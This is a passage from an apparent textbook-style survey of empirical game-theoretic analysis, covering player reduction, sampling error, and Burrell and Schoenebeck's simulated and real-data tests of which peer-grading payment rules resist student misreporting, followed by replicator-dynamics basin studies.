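- For honesty, the one student is honest, and the others are 33 honest students, 33 hedgers and 33 who report all 10s. The class has 34 honest students, 33 hedgers and 33 who report all 10s.
- For hedging, the other three players are two honest ones and one who reports all 10s. The class has 66 honest students, one hedger and 33 who report all 10s.
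- For all 10s, the class has 66 honest students, 33 hedgers and one student who reports all 10s.

Four players and seven strategies give C(10, 4) = 210 reduced profiles. To fill in their payoffs, the researcher must simulate every combination of one student's strategy (seven options) with the strategies of the three groups of 33 (C(9, 3) = 84 options). This makes 588 classes, about one in 2.9 million of the profiles in the full game.

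Everybody using the same strategy is an equilibrium of the small game if and only if it is one of the full game, because both checks compare a uniform class with the same class after one student has switched. For a rule that rewards each student by comparison with one random classmate, the reduction preserves all other results too, since the expected reward depends only on the average share of each strategy. The four-player version of output agreement, for example, gives the correct tipping share of 31%.

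Other rules may behave differently at shares between the simulated ones. In the four-player version, the share of a student's classmates who use a given misreport can only be zero, one third, two thirds or all. If a rule failed only when between 5% and 25% of the class misreported, this version would miss the failure, but Burrell and Schoenebeck's steps of ten would catch it. With ten players, each of the nine others represents 11 students, so the steps are finer, but the researcher has to simulate 35,035 classes.

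Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested the method on games small enough to solve in full, with 12 agents and six strategies. In congestion games, the four-player version came close to the true equilibrium. The sets of strategies in use differed by 0.10 strategies on average, compared with 1.05 for hierarchical reduction. In a game where agents decide how much credit to extend to one another, the sets differed by 1.60 strategies, compared with 3.72. The method was clearly more accurate than hierarchical reduction in both cases, but an error of 1.60 strategies out of six is large.

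According to Wellman and colleagues, the error from player reduction can be arbitrarily large in the worst case, although deviation-preserving reduction has been reasonably accurate for a range of natural games. *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (2023) describes researchers using reductions "in the hope" that the results carry over, and proposes faster ways to solve large symmetric games. A researcher who uses a reduction can treat its equilibria as candidates and check each one by simulating what happens when one agent switches strategy in the full class.

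### Using the same luck twice

A simulated student's payment depends on both strategy and luck, such as which essays the student receives and how harsh the other graders are. Burrell and Schoenebeck remove much of this luck by pairing their runs. In each repetition, they generate a class and a semester of grading and calculate the payments. They then switch one randomly chosen honest student's reports to the misreporting strategy and recalculate the payments with the same random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so that the switch is the only difference. They record how many places the student gains in the class ranking, repeat this 100 times for each population, and average the gains.

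The benefit of pairing runs depends on how strongly their results are correlated. If both results have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). The rank of a random student in a class of 100 has a standard deviation of about 29 places. If the two ranks came from unrelated runs, the average gain over 100 repetitions would have a standard error of about 4.1 places. If pairing produced a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would be 1.3 places, and a researcher would need 1,000 repetitions without pairing to match it.

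Pairing helps less when switching strategies changes which random draws lead to a high payoff. In the two-state example with one essay and an honest peer, if the grader saw a 0, honest reporting is rewarded exactly when always saying 1 is not. As a result, pairing reduces the standard deviation of the payoff difference only from 0.66 to 0.64.

Pairing can also fail if the whole program takes its random draws from a single sequence. A student who adds noise to their reports uses extra draws, which shift all the later ones, so the second run contains a different class. Giving the switching student a separate sequence prevents this.

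Researchers can also reduce noise by correcting for luck that the simulation can measure. Wellman and colleagues describe a simulated supply chain in which each run took seven hours of processor time and profits depended heavily on customer demand. The researchers estimated how profit varied with demand, then adjusted each strategy's average for the demand in its runs. This cut the number of runs they needed by up to half. In peer grading, a researcher could make the same adjustment for the effort level and bias of the student who switches, since the simulation records both.

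### How many runs are enough

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation across runs divided by the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The standard error is enough to judge one average, but each additional average is another chance of error. In a study with 54 averages, 95% confidence in each one separately doesn't give 95% confidence in all of them together.

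Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe number of runs if the runs are independent and the outcome always lies within a known range. To estimate M averages to within ε, all at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to make

m ≥ c² ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

runs for each, where c is the width of the range. The M inside the logarithm is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error equally among the averages. For 54 averages of an outcome between 0 and 1, such as the share of essays that receive the right grade, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ln(2,160)/0.005, or 1,536 runs each and 82,944 in total.

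| Averages to estimate | Error allowed | Runs for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 54 | 0.05 | 1,536 |
| 588 | 0.05 | 2,014 |
| 1,705,904,746 | 0.05 | 4,990 |
| 54 | 0.01 | 38,390 |

Covering more profiles adds little to the number of runs needed for each one, because that number grows only with the logarithm of M, the number of profiles. Making the estimates five times as precise takes 25 times as many runs per profile.

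The inequality allows for the worst possible variation within the range of outcomes, so it can require far more runs than necessary. A gain in rank can be anywhere from −99 to +99 places, so estimating 54 average gains to within one place would take about 150,500 runs each. If the standard deviation of a gain were 13 places, as in the pairing example, the usual normal approximation would give about 1,800. Bennett's inequality, a related bound, uses the variance as well as the range, so the researcher has to know or estimate the variance first. For 54 outcomes between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a version that Wellman and colleagues give requires 164 runs instead of 1,536.

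Errors in estimated payments also affect conclusions about equilibria. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, a comparison between two payments can be wrong by 2ε. Every true equilibrium then has an estimated regret of at most 2ε, but a profile with an estimated regret that low can have a true regret of up to 4ε. With ε = 0.05, an agent could still gain 0.20 by deviating from a profile that passes this test, a gain as large as the advantage of honesty over always saying 1 in an honest class under output agreement.

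Noise also tends to inflate regret, because regret is the largest of several estimated gains. If none of the 12 possible switches from a profile has any real effect, and each estimated gain has an independent standard error of 1.3 places, the largest of the 12 estimates will still average about two places.

After the runs, a bootstrap gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. The researcher draws new samples at random from the existing runs, with repeats allowed, rebuilds the payoff table and recalculates the regret of the chosen profile, repeating the process many times. Wellman and colleagues try this on a small auction game with 20 runs per profile. The guarantee calculated before the runs was that every payoff was within about 5.6 of its true value, which is too loose to be useful because the payoffs themselves are between 1.7 and 5.7. The bootstrap estimated the equilibrium's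 regret at 0.24 on average and below 0.72 with 95% confidence, while the true regret was 0.01.

Running every profile the same number of times is rarely the best use of computing time. Jordan and colleagues point out that some profiles are clearly poor candidates for equilibrium after a few runs. Later algorithms run every profile a few times, then stop sampling a profile once its payoffs are estimated precisely enough or it almost certainly isn't an equilibrium.

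### Empirical game-theoretic analysis

Wellman and colleagues call the method that combines these steps empirical game-theoretic analysis. The researcher simulates some profiles, uses them to estimate a payoff table called the empirical game, and looks for equilibria in that table. The result determines the next simulations, which may test more switches from a promising profile, add runs where the noise is too large, or include a new strategy from an automated search. The researcher repeats this cycle until the remaining candidates have passed every check that the researcher has the resources to run.

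For peer grading, the first round of simulations could cover the 588 classes of the four-player reduction. The researcher would then solve the reduced game, simulate full classes of 100 at each equilibrium and after each switch by a single student, and finally search for a misreport that does better than any on the list.

The empirical game can differ from the real course because of sampling noise, missing strategies and mistakes in the simulator. The formulas for choosing the number of runs account only for sampling noise. A researcher could make a million runs of every profile and still be wrong because no student in the simulation grades essays by their introductions.

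### Choosing the rules

Once researchers can predict how participants will respond to a set of rules, they can compare rules. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, treat this comparison as a search over a rule's settings. For each setting, the researcher runs an empirical game-theoretic analysis, finds the stable profiles and scores the outcome. Unlike an ordinary parameter sweep, this method lets participants change their strategies when the setting changes.

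Their example came from the Trading Agent Competition, a tournament for automated traders. In its supply-chain game, six programs acted as manufacturers that bought parts and sold finished computers over a simulated year. In 2003, most of them placed huge orders on the first day, when parts were cheapest, before they knew anything about customer demand. The organisers wanted entrants to work on other problems, such as scheduling factories and adjusting to new information. For 2004 they changed the suppliers' prices and introduced a charge for storing parts, which they raised fivefold after the qualifying round. First-day orders still rose by 14% in games where no program blocked the others' orders.

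Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman, in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, investigated whether any storage charge would have worked. Each of six copies of their own entry, Deep Maize, could multiply its usual first-day order by 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5. They tried annual storage charges of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200% of the parts' value, with 462 possible profiles for each. In six months they ran 2,670 games, covering about 10% of the profiles. They predicted behaviour by fitting three kinds of regression to ten random profiles per charge, and separately by searching for profiles with low regret.

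All the methods predicted that higher charges would reduce early buying, but not by enough. At a charge of 100%, the average in the 2004 tournament, they predicted that the six multipliers would add up to between 3.0 and 4.5. A total of 3.0 commits a third of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game. Vorobeychik and colleagues wanted a total below 2.0, and extending the trend in a straight line suggested that a charge of 320% would achieve it. When they simulated that charge, the total was still 2.7 to 3.3, and the traders almost always lost money. They concluded that no reasonable charge was likely to have had the desired effect.

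The evidence for that conclusion is rough. Kiekintveld and colleagues treated a profile as stable if no switch they had tested gained more than $2.5 million, a large tolerance in a tournament whose winner averaged $10.3 million and finished $3.8 million ahead of third place. They tested six versions of one program, which differed only in the size of their first-day orders, and their search couldn't rule out other equilibria. Even so, buying in the tournament was somewhat higher than their highest prediction, so the simulations had, if anything, understated the problem.

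A designer can easily test five settings of one charge, but needs a more efficient search to choose several settings. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, 2021) gives an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a nearly optimal setting from a finite list. For continuous settings, the thesis uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. A course could use the same approach to choose how many essays each student grades or how many the staff check. Areyan Viqueira notes that the search is only as good as the strategies available to the simulated participants, and devotes a large part of the thesis to writing better bidding strategies for advertising auctions.

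## A full test: payment rules for peer grading

Burrell and Schoenebeck compared twelve payment rules for peer grading, in which students earn credit for grading one another. For each rule, they measured how closely the payments followed the accuracy of honest graders and how much a student could gain by misreporting. The rules whose payments followed accuracy best also rewarded misreporting, and most of the rules that resisted misreporting had payments that followed accuracy poorly. The best compromise was a rule that uses a statistical model of how students grade, although a later version of the study makes that result less clear.

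### The rules

The simplest rule compares each grade with the consensus, which is the average of the four grades that a submission receives. The student loses the squared difference, averaged over the submissions they marked. Some instructors use such rules, but no theorem guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium, and in the simulated class it isn't one. A student's own grade makes up a quarter of the consensus, so its distance from the consensus is three-quarters of its distance from the other three students' average. Ignoring rounding and the ends of the scale, an honest student among honest classmates loses about 1.64 per submission. A student who hedges, by reporting halfway between their signal and the class average of 7, loses about 1.01. Hedging halves the student's own error, which reduces the loss by more than the discarded information adds to it.

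A model-based version replaces the consensus with an estimate of the true score, computed with Piech and colleagues' statistical model of grader bias and reliability. The rule can also subtract each student's estimated bias before scoring the grades they gave.

Output agreement pays 1 for matching a peer's grade. To reduce the role of luck, Burrell and Schoenebeck average the payment over all three possible peers, as they do for every rule that pairs students. Their version of the peer truth serum divides the payment for a match by the frequency of that grade in earlier assignments. The first assignment has no past grades to use, so the rule treats all eleven grades as equally common and pays 11 times as much as output agreement.

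The other eight rules are versions of Schoenebeck and Yu's pairing rule. They use the ratio of how often two grades occur together on the same submission to how often they would by chance. J is this ratio for the grades two students gave a submission they both marked, and K is the ratio for the grades they gave two different submissions. The designer chooses one of four standard divergences, which measure the distance between probability distributions, and each leads to a different payment. The last two columns show the payment when K is 1.

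| Divergence | Payment | If J = 1.5 | If J = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ sign(J − 1) − ½ sign(K − 1) | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 1 + ln J − K | +0.41 | −4.61 |
| Chi-squared | 2J − K² − 1 | +1.00 | −1.98 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2 − 1/√J − √K | +0.18 | −9.00 |

The total variation version works like the correlated agreement rule, because it considers only whether two grades occur together more or less often than chance. In the Kullback-Leibler version, the ln J term is the logarithm of the probability that a student's report implies for the peer's grade, minus a term that the student can't affect. The rule therefore scores each report logarithmically as a forecast of the peer's grade, so an accurate forecast earns the most on average. If the ratios are correct and the peers are honest, the average of K is 1 whatever the student reports, and honest reporting is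 the best choice.

Each divergence has a generic and a model-based version. The generic version estimates the ratios by counting pairs of grades, using each half of an assignment's submissions for the other half's ratios. In a class of 100, each half supplies 300 pairs of grades for a table of 121 cells, so many cells are nearly empty. The model-based version calculates the ratios with a formula from the statistical model of graders. It can tailor them to each pair of students, which the generic version has too little data to do.

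Burrell and Schoenebeck adjusted the model-based rules after seeing how they performed in simulation. The rules did best with heavily restricted estimates of reliability, so they gave every student the same reliability, that of a grader who looks at each submission three times, although the average simulated student looks twice. They implemented the generic rules as closely as possible to the original descriptions, so the model-based rules had some advantage.

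### Whether payments follow accuracy

Burrell later formally defined measurement integrity, the link between payment and accuracy, as the expected value of corr(q, r), where q lists the quality of each student's grading, r lists their payments, and corr is a correlation coefficient between −1 and 1. The expectation is over all the classes the simulation could generate and any random choices the payment rule makes. In the main experiments, a student's grading counts as better when the squared difference between their grades and the true scores is smaller.

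Every student in this test was honest, so that misreporting couldn't affect the results. Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated 50 semesters for each number of assignments from 1 to 15, with 500 students in each semester. They added up each student's payments and errors, then calculated several measures of how well the two agreed. The most useful here is Kendall's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is the share of student pairs that the payments rank correctly minus the share they rank incorrectly, so a value of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are ranked correctly.

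The two squared-error rules were clearly the best. Their rank correlation with accuracy rose to about 0.8 as the number of assignments grew, and their linear correlation with it was nearly perfect. Of the other rules, only the model-based Kullback-Leibler and Hellinger rules did better than output agreement, and not at every point. In Burrell and Schoenebeck's charts, output agreement and the rules that failed to beat it reached a rank correlation of about 0.4 at most, a level at which roughly 70% of pairs are in the right order.

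The Hellinger rule ranked students well but had a much weaker linear correlation, because it occasionally gave a student an extremely negative payment. As the table of payments shows, it imposes a far larger penalty than the other rules when two grades almost never occur together. These penalties would distort a course mark that adds up the payments, but would hardly matter if the course used only the ranking.

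Measuring quality by squared error also includes luck, since a student who guesses can happen to be right. In a second set of experiments, Burrell and Schoenebeck instead defined quality as effort, the setting that determines how many looks a student takes. All the rules did much worse. The best one, model-based squared error, put at least 65% of pairs in the right order in half of the simulated semesters, compared with 50% expected by chance. Burrell concludes that such rules may reward a student for moving into the top half of the class but give them little reason to improve from tenth place to ninth.

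Burrell and Schoenebeck also tested how much a ranking by effort depends on luck, by grading the same submissions with the same class 50 times. The variance of the rank correlation was almost always below 0.006. A variance of 0.006 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.077, and a change of that size would reorder about 190 of the 4,950 pairs of students, or 4%. The paper calls the variance negligible because a change of 0.006 in the correlation would reorder only about 15 pairs, but that comparison treats the variance as if it were a standard deviation.

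### Whether misreporting pays

To test misreporting, Burrell and Schoenebeck used the paired runs described earlier. They simulated classes of 100 students over ten assignments, switched one honest student to a misreporting strategy that 10 to 90 classmates already used, and averaged the change in that student's rank over 100 repetitions.

For each rule, the table gives the largest average gain, in places, that any strategy achieved. The paper presents these results as charts, so the figures for the simulated class are accurate only to within about ten places. The last column comes from a rerun on real grades, described in the section on the four real semesters.

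| Rule | Theoretical guarantee | Payment follows accuracy | Largest gain, simulated | Largest gain, real grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error from consensus | None | Best | 45 | 30 |
| Squared error, model-based | None | Best | 45 | 40 |
| Output agreement | Truthful equilibrium | Benchmark | 50 | 40 |
| Peer truth serum | Equilibrium in helpful reports | Below benchmark | 30 | 0 |
| Total variation, generic | Approximately strongly truthful | Below benchmark | 20 | 5 |
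| Chi-squared, generic | Same | Below benchmark | 30 | 20 |
| Kullback-Leibler, generic | Same | Below benchmark | 50 | 40 |
| Hellinger, generic | Same | Below benchmark | 50 | 40 |
| Total variation, model-based | Same | Below benchmark | 0 | Below 0 |
| Chi-squared, model-based | Same | Below benchmark | 0 | 0 |
| Kullback-Leibler, model-based | Same | Mostly above benchmark | 0 | 5 |
| Hellinger, model-based | Same | Mostly above benchmark | 20 | 15 |

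Hedging was the most dependable way to beat the squared-error rules. Students who hedged gained many places on average, and the gain varied relatively little between simulations. It also hardly depended on how many others hedged, so a student could expect to benefit without knowing what classmates were doing.

The gain from reporting all 10s depended much more on how the rest of the class graded. Suppose three of a submission's four graders give it a 10 and an honest student gives it a 7. The consensus is 9.25, so the honest student loses about 5.1 under the squared-error rule but would have lost nothing by also giving a 10. Once many students were giving only 10s, the strategy paid well under both squared-error rules, output agreement and the model-based Hellinger rule. The model-based Kullback-Leibler rule was the only exception among the five rules that Burrell and Schoenebeck examined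 most closely. Under that rule, the average gain from misreporting was almost never above zero for any strategy or number of misreporters.

Small differences in these averages mean little. The variance of a student's gain reached about 3,000 under the peer truth serum, so the average of 100 repetitions has a standard error of about 5.5 places. The standard error reached about 5 under the model-based Kullback-Leibler rule. An average gain of three places under either rule could easily be noise, but a gain of 40 or 50 could not.

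### How well the theorems predicted the results

The theoretical guarantees helped somewhat in predicting the results. The two squared-error rules have no guarantee and were among the easiest to exploit. Output agreement has one but was just as easy to exploit, because its guarantee requires that a peer is more likely to have seen the same grade as the student than any other grade, and the simulated class doesn't meet this condition. A typical student who sees a 4 should expect peers to have seen about 5.5, so moving the report toward the class average makes a match more likely. The peer truth serum has a weaker guarantee than output agreement but allowed smaller gains.

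The eight divergence rules have the same guarantee under the same assumption, yet their largest gains ranged from about zero to about 50 places. The guarantee is approximate, and its error depends on how accurately the rule estimates the ratios. A theorem can leave that estimate unspecified, but a real course has to make it from a few hundred pairs of grades. Whether a rule counted pairs or fitted a model made more difference than the strength of its theorem.

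Burrell and Schoenebeck also tried several rules of their own, but none did substantially better on both tests. One added a small bonus for grades far from 7, to discourage hedging. Another paid students according to how much their grades improved the estimated scores. It was slow to run and measured accuracy poorly even when the researchers gave it the true scores.

### Correcting for bias

The good results for the model-based Kullback-Leibler rule depend on whether it subtracts each student's estimated bias. In the 2022 paper, the model-based rules subtracted this bias throughout the misreporting test. The accuracy test appears to have used uncorrected grades, because Burrell's dissertation reports the same results and states that it left out the correction for that test. If so, the paper's summary chart combined one version's accuracy with another version's resistance to misreporting.

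Burrell reran the misreporting test without the correction. The Kullback-Leibler rule still gave little or no reward to most misreports, but its largest average gain was around 45 places, and the Hellinger rule rewarded misreporting fairly strongly. Restoring the correction brought the Kullback-Leibler rule's gains back to about zero, but adding it to the accuracy test made the payments follow accuracy much less closely.

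The correction discourages misreporting. For example, if a student gives only 10s, the model treats the student as a generous grader and subtracts a little over two points from each report. The result is a constant grade close to the class average, which earns little under the Kullback-Leibler rule.

The drawback of bias correction comes from how the study defines accuracy. Suppose one student marks everything exactly two points too high, and another has no bias but makes random errors with a variance of 2. The first has a mean squared error of 4 and the second has 2, so the second is the better grader by the study's definition. Perfect bias correction would remove all of the first student's error, and that student would earn more than the second. A course might well prefer that outcome, since a consistent two-point bias is easy to remove when calculating final grades. When Burrell defined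 quality as effort, the correction helped the model-based rules on both tests.

Misreporting also affects how closely payments follow effort. In the dissertation's simulations, model-based squared error had the highest rank correlation with effort when the whole class was honest, but the model-based Hellinger rule had the highest when half of the class hedged. A comparison that assumes everyone is honest can therefore lead to the wrong rule for a class in which many students misreport, even if the payments are meant only to identify diligent graders.

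### Four semesters of real grades

Burrell and Schoenebeck repeated both tests on grades from the algorithms course at Northwestern University. The four semesters had 94, 86, 49 and 65 students, and between 1,586 and 4,080 peer grades each. The course graded out of 100 in 2017 and out of 30 in 2019, so they converted all marks to the 0 to 10 scale.

For the accuracy test, they divided each semester's assignments into four blocks and left out students who had no usable grades in at least one block. The results were much noisier than in the simulation. In both autumn semesters, at least one rule had a negative rank correlation at some point, meaning it tended to pay less accurate graders slightly more. Averaged over all four semesters, the best five rules were the same as in the simulation. The two squared-error rules came first. The model-based Kullback-Leibler rule, output agreement and the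 model-based Hellinger rule followed, with no reliable difference among these three. The two model-based divergence rules did especially well after the first block, when there was the least data.

This test probably favours the squared-error rules. Real submissions have no known true score, so the researchers used the grades that the course had awarded. Instructors set some of these, and an algorithm that combined instructor grades with peer grades set the others. Where the algorithm set the grade, the supposed truth came partly from the same reports that the rules were scoring, which gives an advantage to a rule that rewards closeness to the average of those reports. This overlap remains even though Burrell and Schoenebeck regard the awarded grades as unbiased because the course had judged them fair enough for its students.

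The misreporting test needed no assumptions about the rest of the class. The researchers changed each student's grades in turn according to one of the strategies, left everyone else's as they were, and recorded the change in that student's rank. The squared-error rules and output agreement were again easy to exploit, especially by hedging, and so were most of the generic divergence rules. The peer truth serum and the four model-based divergence rules largely resisted misreporting, and the generic total variation rule resisted it to some extent.

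The largest average gains on real grades, about 40 places, are close to the maximum, although they look smaller than the simulated ones. The average student starts in the middle of the ranking, so even in the class of 94 the average gain can't be more than about 46 places. In at least one semester under output agreement, a student who applied the most profitable misreporting strategy to all the grades they gave would, on average, have risen nearly to the top of the class.

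Reporting all 10s was less effective here than in the simulation because only one student did it at a time. The real grades contain whatever mix of honesty and misreporting the students had chosen, and no semester had 70 or 80 students giving only 10s. The rerun can therefore show whether a single student would have gained, but it gives no evidence about what would happen if many students did the same. It also treats every original grade as honest. If a student had already hedged, the test hedges their grades a second time and measures the gain from that.

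The correction for bias also mattered here. Burrell found that, without it, the Hellinger rule resisted misreporting better than the Kullback-Leibler rule, the reverse of the simulated result. The largest average gain under the Kullback-Leibler rule was about 25 places without the correction and about 5 with it. A designer who had seen only the simulation would have chosen the wrong uncorrected rule for this course.

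### Weak points in the design

Each simulated class contains only one kind of misreporter. Burrell and Schoenebeck acknowledge that this could limit how far their results generalise, but argue that this is less of a concern because resistance to misreporting is "more or less binary", with most rules either rewarding misreporting in nearly every population or punishing it in nearly every one. The dissertation adds that the model-based Kullback-Leibler and Hellinger rules don't fit this pattern without bias correction. These two rules offer the best balance between accuracy and resistance, so designers are most likely to consider them, and testing them on mixed populations would be most informative. The rerun on real grades includes mixed populations, but only the four mixtures that happened to occur.

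The list of strategies also favours some rules over others. Three of the six strategies (hedging, reverting to the class average and merging grades) mostly move reports toward the average, and none exaggerates a student's opinion. Students should earn more by exaggerating under the peer truth serum. A normal approximation to the simulated class suggests that, once the rule has accurate estimates of how common each grade is, a student who sees a 5 among honest classmates earns about 17% more on average by reporting a 3. Honest classmates are less likely to have given a 3 than a 5, but the rule pays enough extra for matching the rarer grade to make up for it. The peer truth serum's good results on real grades therefore show that it resists hedging, but are little evidence of whether students could exploit it by exaggerating.

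The test compares a class with a given number of misreporters to the same class with one more, chosen at random, so it can't show whether 30 honest students would gain by switching together. The average gain can also hide differences between students. Graders who know they are careless or badly biased have more to gain from hedging than careful graders do, so a rule with an average gain of zero could still tempt the weakest graders, whose reports are the biggest concern.

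Measuring the gain in rank suits a class graded on a curve, but it can hide changes in the payments. Under the squared-error rule, hedging raises a student's payment by about 0.63 per submission when the other three graders are honest. When all three hedge, it raises the payment by about 1.21, because the student's report now moves toward the same average as theirs. The gain in rank hardly changes with the number of hedgers in the simulation, since the other hedgers' payments rise too. A platform that paid workers in proportion to their scores would need to know about the larger figure.

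Finally, the simulated students never learn. Burrell and Schoenebeck fix the number of misreporters, and a student who loses by misreporting does not return to honesty on the next assignment. They leave learning to future work, but conjecture that the rules that best balance accuracy and resistance to misreporting would also be the most efficient at teaching students to be honest.

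## Judging which mixes of strategies could arise

Some of the worst results in the peer grading test come from classes where 80 or 90 of 100 students give every submission a 10. Burrell and Schoenebeck see simulation's ability to cover classes that students learning from experience would be unlikely to form as an advantage. A designer still has to decide whether a failure in such a class is a reason to reject the rule.

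Wellman and colleagues object that agent-based modelling alone is too flexible. One way to meet this objection is to let the simulated participants change strategy based on what they earn, and to take seriously only the mixes of strategies they reach.

### The replicator equation

The usual model of this process comes from biology, where it describes how successful traits spread. Let x_k be the share of the population using strategy k, u_k the expected payment to that strategy given everyone else's behaviour, and ū the average payment across the population. The replicator equation is

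dx_k/dt = x_k (u_k − ū).

In the replicator equation, a strategy that earns more than average spreads, and it spreads faster the more it earns and the more people already use it. This can describe people copying others who do better. It also describes people learning alone, because the equation is the limit, for very small steps, of a standard learning rule in which each person raises the weight on a strategy in proportion to what it would have earned.

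In the two-state essay example under output agreement, honest grading and always saying 1 earn the same when about 31% of graders always say 1. A class that starts below that share moves toward honest grading, and one that starts above it moves toward always saying 1.

| Always saying 1 at the start | Honesty earns | Always 1 earns | Average | Initial change in the share | Final class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
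| 25% | 0.700 | 0.663 | 0.691 | −0.7 points per unit of time | Everyone honest |
| 35% | 0.680 | 0.708 | 0.690 | +0.6 points per unit of time | Everyone always says 1 |

Both classes start slowly, because the two strategies earn nearly the same. The first takes about 27 units of time to fall below 1% misreporters, and the second takes about 24 to rise above 99%. A unit of time has no fixed length in assignments, so the equation predicts where a class is heading much better than how long it will take to get there.

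The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting profiles from which an adapting population reaches it. With only these two strategies, the honest equilibrium's basin covers 31% of the possible mixes. The tipping point is also an equilibrium, since everyone earns the same there, but any small disturbance pushes the class away from it. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) proves, for a set of games that includes coordination games on networks, that the starting points leading to unstable equilibria have zero total volume. A simulated population that starts at random will therefore almost never settle on one.

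Adding "always say 0" shrinks the honest basin to about 21% of the possible mixes. With this strategy in the mix, a class can end up with everyone saying 1 even if honesty earns the most in the first round. Take a class with 48% honest graders, 32% who always say 1 and 20% who always say 0. Honesty earns 0.626, always saying 1 earns 0.584 and always saying 0 earns 0.416, so the deviation gain is negative for every misreport at the start. The graders who always say 0 then dwindle, which helps those who always say 1 more than it helps the honest ones. By the time few who always say 0 are left, about 38% of the class always says 1. That is above the tipping share, so the class drifts to everyone saying 1.

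### Basin sizes for peer grading rules

In the study that introduced the two-state example, Shnayder and colleagues compare payment rules by the size of the honest basin. They start with hand-made settings with two grades, where a two-dimensional diagram can show the whole basin.

In the two-state example, honest reporting had a small basin of attraction under output agreement. It had none in a second setting, where graders see good work in 60% of weak essays and 90% of good ones. A grader there who sees weak work should expect an honest peer to disagree two times in three, so honest reporting isn't an equilibrium.

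They also tested an older rule by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, which treats each report as a forecast of a peer's report and scores the forecast. The designer must know how often graders see each grade, but this knowledge gives little protection. In the two-state example, the tipping shares are about 35% for always saying 1 and 31% for always saying 0, the reverse of those for output agreement. In the second setting, the two uninformative equilibria attracted classes much more strongly than honesty did.

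The most instructive failure is a 2009 rule that Jurca and Faltings designed to remove equilibria in which everyone gives the same report. It compares each report with three other graders' reports on the same essay. A grader who says 1 earns β if exactly two of the three said 1, and a tiny amount ε if none did. A grader who says 0 earns α if exactly one of the three said 1, and ε if all three did. Any other combination pays nothing. If the whole class says 1, everyone earns 0 and a single grader can gain ε by saying 0, so universal agreement is not an equilibrium.

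The adapting population nevertheless settled very close to universal agreement. If a small share p of reports are 0 and the rest are 1, exactly one of three sampled reports is a 0 with probability of about 3p, so saying 1 earns about 3pβ and saying 0 earns about ε. When p is above ε/(3β), saying 1 earns more and p falls, and when p is below it, saying 0 earns more and p rises. With β = 1 and ε = 0.03, the class settles with about 1% of reports being 0, and the reports carry almost no information about the essays.

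Nobody would plan to reach that resting point, because with α also equal to 1, each grader in the two-state example would earn about 0.03 there, against about 0.28 in an honest class. The graders reached this mixture of reports by adapting, without coordinating. The theorem behind the rule is correct, but it covers only equilibria in which everybody uses the same fixed report, so it leaves out mixtures.

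Rules that use several essays per grader did better. Under the bonus-and-penalty rule, every starting mix of honest and constant reporters led to honesty in any two-grade setting where graders' signals agree more than chance. The logarithmic peer truth serum has the same property in theory, if each essay has unlimited graders. Its reward is the logarithm of the share of an essay's other graders who gave the same grade, divided by the share of the whole class who gave it. With three, eight or even 16 graders per essay, constant reporting became attractive once enough of the class agreed on the report. The logarithm falls steeply at low shares, so honest graders' average reward drops when agreement varies between essays, while a class that always gives the same report avoids this loss. For example, if one of three peers agrees half the time and all three agree the other half, the average share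 is 2/3, whose logarithm is −0.41, but the average of the logarithms is −0.55.

Shnayder and colleagues tested realistic settings using the peer assessments from an online course provider described earlier, which covered 104 questions from 17 courses. Nine questions had two possible grades, 67 had three, 25 had four and three had five. Each question had at least 100 assessments. For every question, they estimated how common each level of quality was and how often graders saw each grade at each level. They then drew 100 starting mixes at random from the order-preserving strategies. The basin size was the percentage of these mixes from which the class became honest.

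The correlated agreement rule and the logarithmic serum with unlimited graders had the largest basins. The serum with three graders per essay did less well, even though its shortened list of strategies favoured it. The direct extension of the bonus-and-penalty rule to several grades had basins that ranged from very small to very large, because many questions violate the condition its guarantee requires. Output agreement and the Miller rule did poorly. The comparison does not include the Jurca and Faltings rule, which exists only for two grades.

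With 100 starts, each basin size has a standard error of up to five percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between the best and worst rules. A more serious limitation is that the simulation assumes every class is infinitely large and grades the same kind of essay in every round. Shnayder and colleagues point out that the method ignores chance variation in payments and the effects of small populations, and both are large when a student grades four essays.

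### How many fixed misreporters can an adapting population withstand?

In the replicator equation, every participant adapts, including the misreporters. Liu and colleagues make the misreporters permanent and let only the others adapt. They measure robustness as M/(N + M), where N is the number of participants who can adapt and M is the largest number of permanent misreporters that leaves the adapting group honest.

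1. Start with N honest participants and one misreporter who never changes.
2. Run the mechanism and calculate the average payoff of each strategy.
3. Pick one adapting participant at random and give them a strategy, with a probability proportional to the number of adapting participants using it times its average payoff.
4. If a strategy has died out among the adapting group, occasionally reintroduce it.
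5. Continue until the shares settle, and check whether the adapting group is still honest, to within one percentage point.
6. Repeat the whole process 50 times. If the group stayed honest every time, add another misreporter and start again. If it left honesty even once, stop and report the previous M.

Step 4 allows a strategy that nobody uses to appear, which can never happen under the replicator equation. Steps 3 and 6 add chance to the model, so a run of unlucky replacements can move a small group away from honesty.

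To check the procedure, Liu and colleagues ran it on games simple enough to solve by hand. In one, two players each choose Left or Right. They earn a each if both choose Left, b each if both choose Right, and nothing otherwise. With a and b as the two advantages, the earlier formula for the tipping share implies that Left can withstand a share of permanent Right-players up to a/(a + b).

With a = b = 1 the answer should be 0.5. The simulation gave 0.448 with 400 adapting players, 0.467 with 600 and 0.475 with 800. These runs used a looser version of step 6 that allowed departures from Left in fewer than 10% of repetitions. Small populations look less robust because chance affects them more. The estimates also approached the calculated values for unequal payoffs and for two other games, so the procedure measures what it is meant to.

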